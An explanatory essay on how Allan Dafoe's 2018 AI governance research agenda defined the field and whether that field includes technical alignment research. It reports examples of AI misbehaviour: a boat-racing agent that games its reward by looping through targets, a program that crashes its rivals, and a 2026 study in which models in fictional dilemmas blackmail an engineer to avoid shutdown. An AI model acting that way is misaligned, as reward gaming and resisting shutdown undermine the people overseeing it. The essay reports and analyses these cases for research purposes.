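# How the 2018 AI Governance Research Agenda Defined Its Field, and Whether the Definition Includes Technical Alignment

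## Background: AI safety, governance and the Oxford group behind the agenda

AI governance is the study of how people make decisions about artificial intelligence, including the norms, company rules, laws and institutions that shape how developers build AI systems and how others use them. AI safety is the technical study of how to build such systems to be safe and beneficial. The two fields developed in the same small community, for some years in the same Oxford offices, and writers have differed on whether making an AI system do what people intend is part of governing AI or a separate job.

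Much of the disagreement over whether AI governance includes alignment research goes back to *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda that Allan Dafoe wrote at the University of Oxford. The agenda defined the field and divided it into three clusters of questions, one of which contains a chapter on AI safety. Some readers take it to include alignment research in AI governance, while others take it to keep the two separate.

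### AI safety, alignment and control

A racing game gives a simple example of what AI safety researchers worry about. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives points as a reward and comes to repeat whatever raises the total. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race, but the points came from hitting targets along the route, and the game did not require a player to cross the finish line to win. According to the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, the agent found a sheltered lagoon with three targets and drove in an endless loop to keep hitting them. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reported that the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored more than it could have by completing the course.

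The learning algorithm raised the score, as it was built to do. The fault lay in the score, which was only a stand-in for what the designers wanted. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) explained the case in terms of "reward shaping", which means giving an agent small bonuses on the way to the real goal. Such bonuses can change which behaviour earns the most reward unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, that means giving every position on the course a value and rewarding the agent by the change in value each time it moves. Moving from a position worth 10 to one worth 15 earns five points and moving back loses five, so a full circle adds up to zero. In CoastRunners, the agent collected the bonus again on every lap.

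The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Dafoe quotes in the agenda, described the problem more generally. A system that optimises over *n* variables, but whose objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. The boat's objective included points but not the finish line or the state of the boat. Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched should turn to gold was granted literally.

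Dafoe separated accidents in which the system is "too dumb" from those in which it is "too clever". His example of the first kind was Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from Twitter users, something the company had failed to foresee. The boat is an example of the second kind. So is another of his examples, a noughts-and-crosses program that learned to beat its rivals with a "memory bomb", in effect by crashing them. Better engineering may remove many of the "too dumb" failures, but the "too clever" ones could get worse as systems improve, because a stronger optimiser finds more ways to get a high score, including some its designers never thought of.

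Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, described the control problem as how to get human intention to control what an advanced AI does. He treated alignment as one aspect of that problem. It means building AI agents whose goals are the intentions of the people they act for. An operator who confines the boat agent to a simulation, or keeps a switch that stops it, has some control over it even though it still pursues the wrong thing. Aligning the agent would mean getting it to pursue the finish line.

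Researchers at Oxford studied how to isolate an AI system and make it safe to interrupt. They also studied how a system might learn human values by observing what people do. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), an insider's history of the institute where Dafoe worked, lists both kinds of work. "Technical alignment" usually means the second kind. It is narrower than AI safety, which also covers reliability and security.

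### What governance covers

Dafoe (2019) used "governance" more broadly than everyday speech, where the word suggests government. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a talk at a conference in Puerto Rico, he gave it two senses. Descriptively, governance is the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. Normatively, it is a good set of such processes, which for Dafoe usually meant effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptable ones. In the handbook chapter he added that governance is "much more than acts of governments".

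A parliament that passes a statute on AI is therefore governing it, but so is a company that forbids its staff to release a model before testers have examined it, and so is a scientific conference that makes authors discuss the likely effects of their work. Dafoe's group worked across this range. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in the group proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI firms would promise in advance to share out any profits above a very high threshold, such as Dafoe's example of a trillion dollars a year. A firm could sign such a promise without any new law. Internationally, Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control, for lessons about powerful technologies in general.

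If a system with the boat's flaw were going to run something important, such as a power grid, an alignment researcher would ask how to specify or teach the right goal. A governance researcher would ask who checks the system before anyone switches it on, who is liable if it fails, and whether the developer might skip the check to catch up with a rival. Put that way, the two jobs look quite distinct, and they call for different training.

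Alignment and governance are harder to separate in the abstract. Dafoe compared the AI control problem with the much older political problem of keeping corporations, armies and parties in line with the people they are supposed to serve. Existing solutions to the political problem are a patchwork that sometimes fails, as in a military coup. He expected the two problems to become entangled as AI systems gain autonomy and give more power to particular groups. The comparison helps explain why someone trained in politics would find the technical problem familiar, although alignment research is still distinct from governance research and political scientists have no special skill at designing reward functions.

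### The Future of Humanity Institute and *Superintelligence*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. James Martin, a donor who saw the twenty-first century as a "make or break century", paid for the first three years. Sandberg, who worked there, says the institute brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study very large questions about civilisation, and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. In its early years the institute employed only three salaried researchers besides the director.

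The institute first worked on the ethics of human enhancement, such as methods that might improve memory or concentration, and moved towards global catastrophic risks during its first years. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or loses its long-term potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which came out in 2014 and sold widely. In 2011 and 2012, while Bostrom was writing it, the institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers. Technical work at Oxford thus began about five years before the governance programme.

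Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far outperforms humans at practically everything that matters. Later safety research adopted two ideas that he and his colleagues had developed. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone doesn't ensure good behaviour. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals have similar reasons to acquire resources and to keep their goals from being changed, since both help with nearly any aim. If both theses are right, a very capable system could do harm even if its designers meant none.

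The book also covered strategy: how fast such a system might emerge, whether its owner could gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and what would follow if many powers had one. So governance researchers treat it as their starting point as readily as safety researchers do. In the agenda, Dafoe recommended it as a rich overview of the issues in his field and picked out four chapters, on the speed of an intelligence explosion, decisive strategic advantage, worlds with several competing powers, and the overall strategic picture. He cited the book again when explaining AI safety, for the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of writing down what humans want.

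Work at the institute had already suggested that technical knowledge might not be enough. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build advanced AI and can move faster by giving up safety. When the winner takes everything, teams in the model have a reason to choose speed over safety. A known safety technique is of little use if the leading team skips it to keep its lead.

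Sandberg gives this kind of worry as the reason for the governance programme. He writes that solving AI safety technically might not be enough, because getting safe development and deployment put into practice was "an entirely separate set of problems". The phrase suggests two separate fields. But it comes from a colleague's 2024 recollection of why the institute widened its work, so it is weak evidence of how Dafoe meant to draw the boundary in 2018.

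### Dafoe and the governance programme

Before he turned to AI, Dafoe studied war as an assistant professor of political science at Yale, working on peace between great powers and on reputation and honour as motives for fighting. He also developed statistical methods and taught them to doctoral students, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* page. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an episode of the careers podcast 80,000 Hours, he told Wiblin and Harris (2018) that AI had interested him since he was an undergraduate. For years he had reassured friends that there was still time, because machines could not beat people at the board game Go, but in 2016 DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaGo could. Dafoe had planned to work on AI once he had tenure. After AlphaGo, he decided not to wait and contacted Bostrom.

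His master's thesis dealt with technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change whatever people want. One of its cases was nineteenth-century Japan, whose rulers tried to keep the outside world away until an American fleet arrived. He concluded that military and economic competition limits how far any society can choose its own path. Much of his later writing on AI is about how the same kind of competition limits the choices of laboratories and great powers.

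Early documents can be confusing because the organisation changed its name more than once. GovAI, as the centre is now known, traces its origins to the Global Politics of AI Research Group, founded at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, which Dafoe set up inside the Oxford institute in 2017. The programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018, and the GovAI annual report for that year presented the change as a signal of growth. The centre was still small, with five full-time researchers and a wider group of affiliates. Dafoe told the University of Oxford that the programme had brought together political scientists, philosophers, physicists, engineers and lawyers.

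Governance was a younger field than AI safety. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe put it about two years behind. He thought AI researchers had noticed the danger before social scientists and policymakers because they were closer to it. Even safety had been slightly disreputable not long before. Dafoe repeated a story about a doctoral student and a supervisor who met at a conference in Puerto Rico and only then discovered that they were both interested in it.

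Dafoe finished a first draft of the agenda in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He wrote it to orient researchers who were new to the subject, and warned them that getting up to speed could take several months. In the preface, he also addresses "scholars, policymakers, and philanthropists" who give priority to extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The people Dafoe thanked included technical researchers such as Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, and Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy, which granted the Oxford institute £13.3 million in 2018.

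With readers like these, a definition of the field could affect whom research groups hired, which projects funders paid for, and which questions newcomers considered part of AI governance. Depending on the definition, a newcomer might spend the first months reading about reward functions or about arms control.

The institute closed on 16 April 2024. It had reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, but from 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising, and Sandberg reports that much of the large grant went unspent because the institute lacked the administrative capacity to hire. GovAI left the university in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, partly to escape the faculty's restrictions and partly because, according to *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, most of its community already worked elsewhere. Ben Garfinkel, one of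 the programme's early researchers, now runs GovAI. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance. He says in *Select Recorded Talks* that he oversees tests for dangerous capabilities as well as policy in that post.

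## How "AI governance" became the name of the whole field, 2017 to mid-2018

In the first half of 2017, Dafoe and his colleagues usually called their field "AI strategy", and governance was one topic within it. By August 2018, when he published the agenda, "AI governance" was the name of the whole field. In talks between those dates, he sometimes used "AI governance" to mean both the whole field and the topic within it. The older label is relevant to whether the field includes technical alignment, because people who spoke of AI strategy usually treated AI safety as separate work.

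### "AI strategy" and "AI grand strategy"

In its update for the first quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) listed four research areas. Two were dangerous pathogens and "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for humanity's long-run future. The other two were about AI. AI safety meant finding computer science techniques for building safer systems, and AI strategy meant understanding how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends would affect the development of advanced AI. Governance structures were therefore one of several topics within AI strategy.

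The Future of Humanity Institute sorted its work only roughly. Its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) listed a survey of AI researchers' forecasts under AI safety, although Dafoe later put forecasting in the agenda's technical landscape cluster. The strategy heading included a paper by Miles Brundage on verifiable and enforceable agreements in AI safety. The update covers the staff one by one, so the headings may have depended more on the person than on the topic.

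Brundage preferred a different umbrella term, "AI policy". His 2017 careers guide for 80,000 Hours, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, defined it as the analysis and practice of society's decisions about AI, whether made by governments or others. He wrote that "AI strategy" sometimes meant the big-picture questions within policy, such as whether AI should be widely or narrowly distributed. 80,000 Hours had a separate guide for aspiring technical safety researchers, and Brundage warned that bad policy could lead to disaster even if they succeeded.

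In his guide, Brundage still raised alignment as a reason for asking policy questions. A powerful system with a badly specified goal could cause a global catastrophe. Even a system that shared its user's goal of making money might pursue that goal illegally, in ways nobody had foreseen during testing. He then asked whether developers could agree in advance on what counts as a risky deployment, and which agreements anyone could enforce. Someone working on those questions would need to know that alignment can fail, but would not need to know how to align a system.

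Dafoe used a grander phrase, "AI grand strategy", in the abstract of a talk in Boston. In international relations, a grand strategy is a state's overall plan for using its military, economic and diplomatic means to secure its long-term interests. Dafoe applied the idea to humanity. He thought grand strategy for AI required careful study of humanity's highest interests, the international dynamics that AI was likely to produce, and the most promising ways to secure a good future. Two clusters in the later agenda cover some of the same ground, since AI politics deals with the dynamics and AI ideal governance with the interests. Nothing in the abstract corresponds to the agenda's technical landscape cluster.

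### Boston, June 2017: safety beside strategy

Dafoe gave the talk, "The AI Revolution and International Politics", at EA Global Boston, an effective altruism conference. *Save the Date for EA Global Boston and San Francisco* (Labenz, 2017) gives the conference dates as 2 to 4 June, so Dafoe spoke about a month before the first draft of the agenda.

Dafoe told the audience that the median AI researcher in a recent survey put a 5% probability on human-level AI turning out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. He saw two broad ways to reduce that probability. One was AI safety, in which computer scientists and mathematicians would help build systems that are unlikely to misbehave. The other was AI strategy, the subject of his talk. He put what he called "the control problem" or "the value alignment problem" under safety.

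He also explained why the strategist should care how hard alignment is. On one conjecture, alignment is manageable if developers have enough time to test the finished system, but almost impossible otherwise. If so, much depends on whether developers have the time and incentive to test, and a race between companies or countries could deprive them of both.

A questioner thought this too optimistic, given that people have argued for thousands of years about what a good life is. Dafoe replied that the conjecture was only about a single person who knows what they want and tries to build a superintelligent machine to advance it. He said that how to combine many people's preferences was a question of political governance, and that what people ought to want was a still deeper question. His version of the technical problem was narrow, and it left much of what others might call "aligning AI with human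 values" to politics and moral philosophy.

Within AI strategy, Dafoe discussed arms races, the military balance and the economics of a world in which a few AI companies produce much of the growth. He wondered what countries such as France or Saudi Arabia would do without a Google of their own. He turned last to "the massive challenge of AI governance", with examples ranging from rules for algorithms in judicial sentencing to the voting system of whatever body would decide how to test and deploy superintelligence. Asked what such a body might look like, he declined to prescribe one but suggested a written constitution, enough transparency for outsiders to check that the body was following it, and a peaceful way to replace the leaders. In this talk, Dafoe used "governance" to mean the design of rules and institutions, and treated arms races and the economics of AI as separate topics.

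### Three clusters, autumn 2017 to January 2018

A draft by Dafoe, circulating by late September 2017, about two months after the first draft of the agenda, divided "AI strategy" into four clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics, AI governance and AI policy. He compared them to the work of building a city, a comparison he kept in the published agenda. Governance was the work of drawing up the ideal master plan, and policy was the work of producing the actual measures for building the city. The policy cluster soon disappeared from the scheme, but Dafoe still mentions a later study of "AI politics, ideal governance, and policy" at the start of the published chapter on the technical landscape.

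The scheme had three clusters by the time Dafoe spoke to 80,000 Hours, apparently in late 2017. Wiblin and Harris published the interview on 18 May 2018, but Dafoe mentions in it that he has just come from lunch after speaking at EA Global London. His own list of talks dates that talk, titled "AI Governance", to 2017, and Labenz's announcement had put the British conference in October or November.

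In the interview, Dafoe used "AI governance" for the third cluster, which covered what people should build if they could cooperate. He put "how difficult safety is" in the technical landscape, along with trends in AI and the political and strategic properties of advanced systems. But he was flexible about the field's name. He said his community had historically called it AI strategy, and "we can also call it AI governance or AI politics". Both were also names of clusters in his scheme.

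On 8 December Dafoe presented the scheme to a technical audience at NIPS, a large machine learning conference. He spoke at *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, a workshop on attacks against AI systems that Steinhardt, Papernot and colleagues had organised. His slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, began with the "AI governance problem" of devising global norms, policies and institutions so that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. That phrase covered everything that followed, while "AI Governance" on its own was the heading of the third cluster, with topics such as the design of an international governing body and the verification of agreements.

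Another slide, however, was headed "Role for AI Researchers in AI Governance", and its first suggestion was that they work on the technical landscape with groups such as the Oxford institute. AI governance in this heading must include the technical landscape, so Dafoe was already using the phrase for both the whole field and one part of it. He also encouraged the researchers to improve public understanding, build an international network for science diplomacy, consider the social impact of their work and choose technical problems that bear on social ones. The last suggestion could cover some alignment research, though he did not name it.

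The slides included safety as part of the technical landscape, where Dafoe listed the "safety production function". In economics, a production function relates inputs to output. Here the output is safety, and the inputs include money, time, talent and computing power. In an appendix, Dafoe asked how much making a "safe, aligned advanced AI" would add to the cost of development, and gave a range from 10% to 1,000%. At the easy end, engineers would have to solve the problem anyway to get a working product, while at the hard end it would be like landing on the moon without a test launch.

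Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to build a system and is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If safety work adds 10% to the time, the laboratory loses about five weeks and keeps most of its lead, but if it adds 100%, the laboratory loses a year and a less careful rival can overtake it. The delay also depends on when the work can happen. Dafoe distinguished safety work that can run in parallel with development from work that has to come at the start or the end, such as testing the finished system. Parallel work may cost the laboratory more money without delaying it much.

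Dafoe's other questions were about the people around the system. He asked whether an accident would harm only the developer or the whole world, whether a developer could demonstrate that its system was safe (rivals would probably want this before trusting an agreement), and whether everyone concerned would agree on what "safe" means. Answering any of these takes some knowledge of alignment, but Dafoe was asking how much developers would have to give up to make a system safe, whereas an alignment researcher would be trying to reduce that amount.

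In its account of the conference, the Future of Humanity Institute (2018) described work on AI safety and AI governance separately. It reported that Owain Evans and Jan Leike had presented work on AI safety at a workshop on aligned AI, and that Dafoe had "presented on AI governance" at the security workshop. In the same update, it advertised one internship in AI policy and governance and another in AI safety and reinforcement learning.

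Dafoe gave the Stanford talk on 25 January 2018 at the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). The abstract, in CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), uses "governance" in the same two ways as the NIPS slides, for the AI governance problem as a whole and for AI governance, the third of its three clusters. The table compares the abstract with the overview in the agenda, which came out seven months later.

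| | CISAC, January 2018 | Dafoe, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the whole | The AI governance problem | AI governance (the "AI governance problem" remains as the name of the problem it addresses) |
| First cluster | **Technical landscape.** What are the trends and possibilities in AI capabilities? What are the likely consequences and externalities? | **Technical landscape.** What could advanced AI do, and when? How fast will progress be? What would safe systems require? |
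| Second cluster | **AI politics.** Who are the actors, and what do they want? How can they avoid dangerous conflict, especially an arms race? | **AI politics.** How will AI affect domestic politics, the world economy and international security? How can countries avoid or escape a race? |
| Third cluster | **AI governance.** What are the options for global governance, and which should people work towards? | **AI ideal governance.** What would people cooperate to build if they could? Which values and institutions would it need? |

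The Stanford abstract mentions neither safety nor alignment. The closest it comes is its question about externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. Dafoe had used the same word at NIPS for the wider damage an unsafe system might do, and in the agenda he counts misaligned AI among the negative externalities. He may therefore have had safety in mind at Stanford too, but the word applies equally well to unemployment or surveillance. The agenda repeats much of the abstract nearly unchanged, but its additions include the risk of "an AI race that sacrifices safety and other values".

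### Why the names may have changed

Dafoe renamed the third cluster but kept its contents. At NIPS he had divided it into "Values and Principles" and "Institutions and Mechanisms". The agenda's chapter on AI ideal governance has sections with the same titles, followed by a third on positive visions.

He gave no reason for the new name in the talks. He may have chosen it because he already called the whole problem the AI governance problem, which made "AI governance" an obvious name for the field that studied it. The third cluster then needed a name of its own, and "ideal" suited its questions about what people would build if they could cooperate.

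The names of the organisations had also been shifting towards "governance". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018), the programme that Dafoe and Bostrom directed had grown out of a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, founded in 2015. In its review of 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute credited the Global Politics of AI Research Group to Dafoe and Carrick Flynn and counted eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. In Boston in June 2017, the host introduced Dafoe as a builder of the "AI Politics and Policy Group", and by the end of the year the institute had launched the Governance of AI Program. A programme with that name would have found it awkward to treat governance as a third of its subject. But the order of events doesn't show whether the programme's name influenced the field's or both reflected a preference that Dafoe already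 had.

The word "strategy" may also have sounded too much like a plan for one side to beat another. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that merely talking about an arms race could make one more likely. But he did not connect that worry to the field's name, so this is only a guess.

The new name was in use shortly before publication. The syllabus *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (Zwetsloot, 2018), dated July 2018, listed Dafoe's document as forthcoming under the title "AI Governance Research Landscape".

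The change seems to have been more a renaming of an existing field than a decision to widen it. In September 2017 a staff member at the Oxford institute, adapting a definition by Dafoe and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, described AI strategy research as the study of how humanity can "best navigate the transition" to advanced AI. The agenda defines AI governance in almost the same words, down to a list of "political, economic, military, governance, and ethical dimensions". Governance makes sense as a dimension of strategy but is odd as a dimension of governance, which suggests that the list came from the earlier definition.

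If the field stayed the same, its relationship with AI safety probably did too, and the new name is no evidence that Dafoe had brought alignment research into governance. The technical landscape is better evidence that he had, because by the end of 2017 it included safety in the scheme, which the Boston talk had not done. But in both the interview and at NIPS, Dafoe included safety there as a question about how difficult it would be.

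## What the August 2018 text says

No single sentence in the agenda settles whether AI governance includes alignment research. The answer depends partly on which passage a reader treats as the definition, because some are much broader than others. Dafoe defines the AI governance problem twice and the field once. He contrasts the field with AI safety in the introduction and returns to the contrast in a footnote about twenty pages later.

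### The problem and the field

In the abstract, Dafoe restates the AI governance problem from his earlier talks, with norms, policies and institutions as the means and beneficial AI as the end. Alignment research serves that end, since a powerful system that ignores its operators' intentions is unlikely to do much good. But a method for learning a reward function from human behaviour isn't a norm, policy or institution, though a rule requiring developers to use it would be. Under the abstract's definition alone, alignment research is either outside AI governance or something that good institutions would bring about.

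But research on the problem goes further than devising institutions. In the abstract, Dafoe divides the field into three clusters, and the technical landscape cluster aims to "understand" the technical inputs, possibilities and constraints for AI. Anyone who wants to write rules for AI has to know what it can do and what limits it. But an alignment researcher is trying to remove a constraint, which is different from understanding it.

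The introduction defines AI governance as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". On its own, this would cover alignment research, because navigating the transition safely obviously includes getting AI systems to do what people intend. The sentence then continues with "focusing on the political, economic, military, governance, and ethical dimensions". This list has no technical dimension, which is a conspicuous omission in a sentence about AI.

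The qualifier "focusing on" narrows the definition, but it is weaker than "limited to". A historian who focuses on economics can still write about battles. The ethical dimension might also include deciding which values an AI system should have, which some people count as part of alignment, although it would hardly include the engineering. The list also seems to come from an older definition of AI strategy, so Dafoe may not have chosen its words with the boundary between governance and technical alignment in mind.

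On the next page, Dafoe distinguishes AI governance from AI safety, noting that people often pair the two. Both aim to help humanity develop beneficial AI. Safety focuses on the technical questions of how AI is built, while governance focuses on "the institutions and contexts in which AI is built and used". Both fields deal with AI while it is being built, so Dafoe is separating the system from its surroundings rather than the work before release from the work after it.

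He then lists what governance should secure for the people who build and use advanced AI, including the right goals, incentives, time, training, resources and "organizational home". The goals here are the developers' and the training is for staff, whereas in alignment research both words usually refer to the machine. Governance of this kind might give a team two more months to deal with a flaw like the boat agent's, but the team would still have to work out how to repair the reward function.

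### A laboratory close to a breakthrough

The next passage is the most inclusive. Dafoe asks the reader to suppose that, a year from now, a leading AI laboratory expects that a big push would give it new superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months, in areas such as persuasion, cyber-operations, engineering or perhaps AI research itself. The laboratory doesn't know which capabilities will come first, whether several small ones might together transform the world, or which deployment plans and governance regimes would lead to good outcomes. Dafoe includes how to build advanced AI safely, and how difficult that will be, among these open questions.

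He then defines the AI governance problem again, as "the problem of preparing for this scenario", together with every other high-stakes implication of advanced AI. This is far wider than the abstract's definition. If preparing for the scenario means answering its questions, then the AI governance problem includes working out how to build AI safely, and therefore includes alignment research.

But Dafoe introduces the questions as things the world would be uncertain about, not as a list of tasks for governance researchers. When he turns to the tasks, he asks what people need to "know and do", what advice they can give to laboratories, governments and the public, and which international arrangements would prevent a dangerous race. The arrangements include technologies and protocols as well as organisations, so he expects some technical products to be useful, but he doesn't say that governance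 researchers would make them.

A little later, Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophic risk: superhuman AI that is "not fully aligned with human values", robust totalitarianism, great-power war and the gradual erosion of values through competition. He argues that building the right institutions is plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with all four. For institutions to be nearly sufficient for dealing with misalignment, they must be able to get someone to solve the technical problem, for example by funding the research and giving it time. A health ministry can end an epidemic in the same sense, although its officials don't develop the vaccine. So Dafoe clearly wants governance to address misalignment, but this doesn't mean that the field itself produces alignment methods.

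### Note 56

Dafoe attached note 56 to the heading of the AI safety chapter, on page 25 of 53. The note has three sentences, and he commits to some more firmly than others.

In the opening sentence, he defines "AI Safety" as the "distinct, specialized field" concerned with the technical aspects of building beneficial and safe AI. This doesn't rule out safety being part of governance, because a distinct, specialised field can belong to a larger one, as cardiology belongs to medicine.

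The sentence after it does rule this out. Dafoe writes that the names of the two fields "can be used as exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" when people sort the tasks that beneficial AI requires. "Exclusive" means that no piece of work falls into both categories, and "exhaustive" means that every piece falls into at least one. If *W* is all the work needed, *S* is AI safety and *G* is AI governance, then

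*S* ∩ *G* = ∅ and *S* ∪ *G* = *W*.

A few pages later, Dafoe includes the alignment of superintelligent systems among the ultimate goals of AI safety. Alignment research is therefore part of AI safety, and because safety and governance don't overlap as the agenda defines them, it falls outside AI governance.

The word "exhaustive" also broadens governance to include any necessary work that is not technical safety research, whether it concerns unemployment or the voting rules of an international body. Some of that work is technical. Dafoe wants governance researchers to measure computing power and forecast progress in AI, which takes technical skill but doesn't make any system safer. Note 56 thus separates building safe AI from all other necessary work, which is not quite the same as separating technical from non-technical work.

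But Dafoe writes only that the two terms "can be used" in this way, which may mean just that the division is convenient. He does not say that they must be used this way or that he always does so himself. The hedge matters because no other sentence in the agenda excludes any overlap between the two fields.

In the final sentence, he says that the agenda summarises the aspects of AI safety "especially relevant to AI Governance". That would be an odd way to select material if safety were part of governance. A medical textbook might leave out some cardiology for lack of space, but not because it was irrelevant to medicine.

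### Three ways to read the agenda

On the **inclusive reading**, alignment research is part of AI governance. The best evidence for this is how Dafoe organised the document. He divides AI governance into clusters, makes the technical landscape one of them, and puts a chapter on AI safety in that cluster. In the overview, he also calls the technical landscape a foundation for "the other clusters of AI governance", and "other" implies that the landscape is one of those clusters too. The laboratory scenario adds the question of how to build AI safely. Note 56 and the contrast in the introduction, the two passages in which he directly compares the fields, are evidence against this reading.

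Those two passages are the main evidence for the **two-field reading**, on which safety and governance are separate fields that together cover the work. Dafoe also separates them in passing. He titles one section of the safety chapter "The Implications of AI Safety for AI Governance", and he calls for "technical and governance research" when discussing international agreements. Apart from the hedge in note 56, the weakness of this reading is that it requires each piece of work to belong to only one field. For example, Dafoe wants governance researchers to estimate how much safety will add to the cost of an AI system. This takes a good grasp of alignment methods, and the result would also help safety researchers decide what to work on.

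On the **input reading**, governance researchers need facts about alignment, including such estimates, but alignment research itself lies outside their field. Dafoe comes close to stating this when he writes that, for the purposes of AI governance, it is important to understand the viability, constraints, costs and properties of safe systems. He thinks governance may need more extreme solutions if safety is expensive and the rewards for getting ahead are large. A governance researcher therefore has to know the cost of safety but can leave reducing it to others.

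Two things in the agenda fit the input reading less well. The scenario includes how to build AI safely as well as how hard it is, and the safety chapter surveys methods in more detail than is needed to estimate what safety requires. The input reading is also one-sided, because Dafoe describes inputs in both directions. His plausible inputs to safety include "norms and institutions conducive to risk reporting", which governance can supply, as well as money and computing power.

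The two-field reading and the input reading are compatible, because the first is about where the boundary between the fields lies and the second is about what one field contributes to the other. Neither is compatible with the inclusive reading.

### Why the safety chapter is weak evidence

The document's structure does not by itself show that the field includes alignment. The field contains the cluster, and the cluster contains the chapter on safety research, including alignment. But the chapter only describes that research, and a book on one field can have a chapter about another.

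In Dafoe's comparison with building a city, the technical landscape covers matters such as trends in the price and strength of steel. A city planner who ignores these trends may approve a bridge that is unaffordable or collapses. The planner has to read about steel, and perhaps commission a study of it, but metallurgy is still a separate field from city planning.

The same cluster has a short section on other strategic technologies, including quantum computing, synthetic biology and hypersonic missiles. Dafoe thinks they are worth studying insofar as they might change the strategic situation around AI. A technology's inclusion in the cluster doesn't make developing it part of AI governance, since designing hypersonic missiles is clearly not AI governance. AI safety is much closer to the subject, and Dafoe gives it far more space. This shows that AI safety is important to the field, but a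 topic can be very important to a field without being part of it.

Dafoe also presents the clusters as a loose arrangement. He writes that AI governance "can be organized in several ways" and that the clusters mark areas where he expects people to talk to one another more. In the preface, he says that he tried to cover comprehensively the questions that could be pivotal, and that this took him into topics beyond his expertise. Given those aims, he would have included a chapter on safety whether or not he considered safety research part of his field.

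The chapter's position does show that some research about safety is governance research. In the overview, Dafoe assigns the cluster the question of whether outsiders will be able to observe that an AI system is safe, since an inspector or a treaty partner would need to. Answering it could take months of reading technical papers. A researcher who surveys alignment methods to find out what an inspector could check is doing governance research in Dafoe's sense, but would be doing safety research if they worked on improving the methods.

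### Four test cases

The choice of reading strongly affects which recent work counts as AI governance. Dafoe wrote the agenda in 2018, so the examples from 2026 are not evidence of what he meant, but they do test how well each reading sorts real work.

#### Training a model to behave well

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists a similar temptation, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. With examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. A data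 set one twenty-eighth the size of the larger one did as well, even though its examples show a user facing the dilemma and the assistant only giving advice.

This work is about how AI is built. It counts as AI governance on the inclusive reading, and as AI safety on the two-field and input readings. Governance researchers could use its finding that models trained on dilemmas very similar to the test improved on the test but not on broader audits of their behaviour. A regulator who accepted the test score as proof of safety could therefore approve a system that still misbehaves elsewhere.

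One part of the work does raise a governance question. The researchers based much of the training on Claude's constitution, a statement, written mostly by Askell and Carlsmith, of the character and values that Anthropic wants the model to have. Who should write such a document, and whom they should consult, is a question about institutions. Dafoe includes "explicit negotiations over the goals of the system" among the possible governance arrangements. But the researchers could have used the same training methods with a constitution written by a different group.

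#### Evaluators inside a company

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The six evaluators are supposed to examine this evidence privately and publish their conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

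The job combines both fields. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described it a month earlier. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage. Embedded evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Verifying commitments is governance under any of the agenda's definitions. Assessing a model's alignment takes the skills of a safety researcher.

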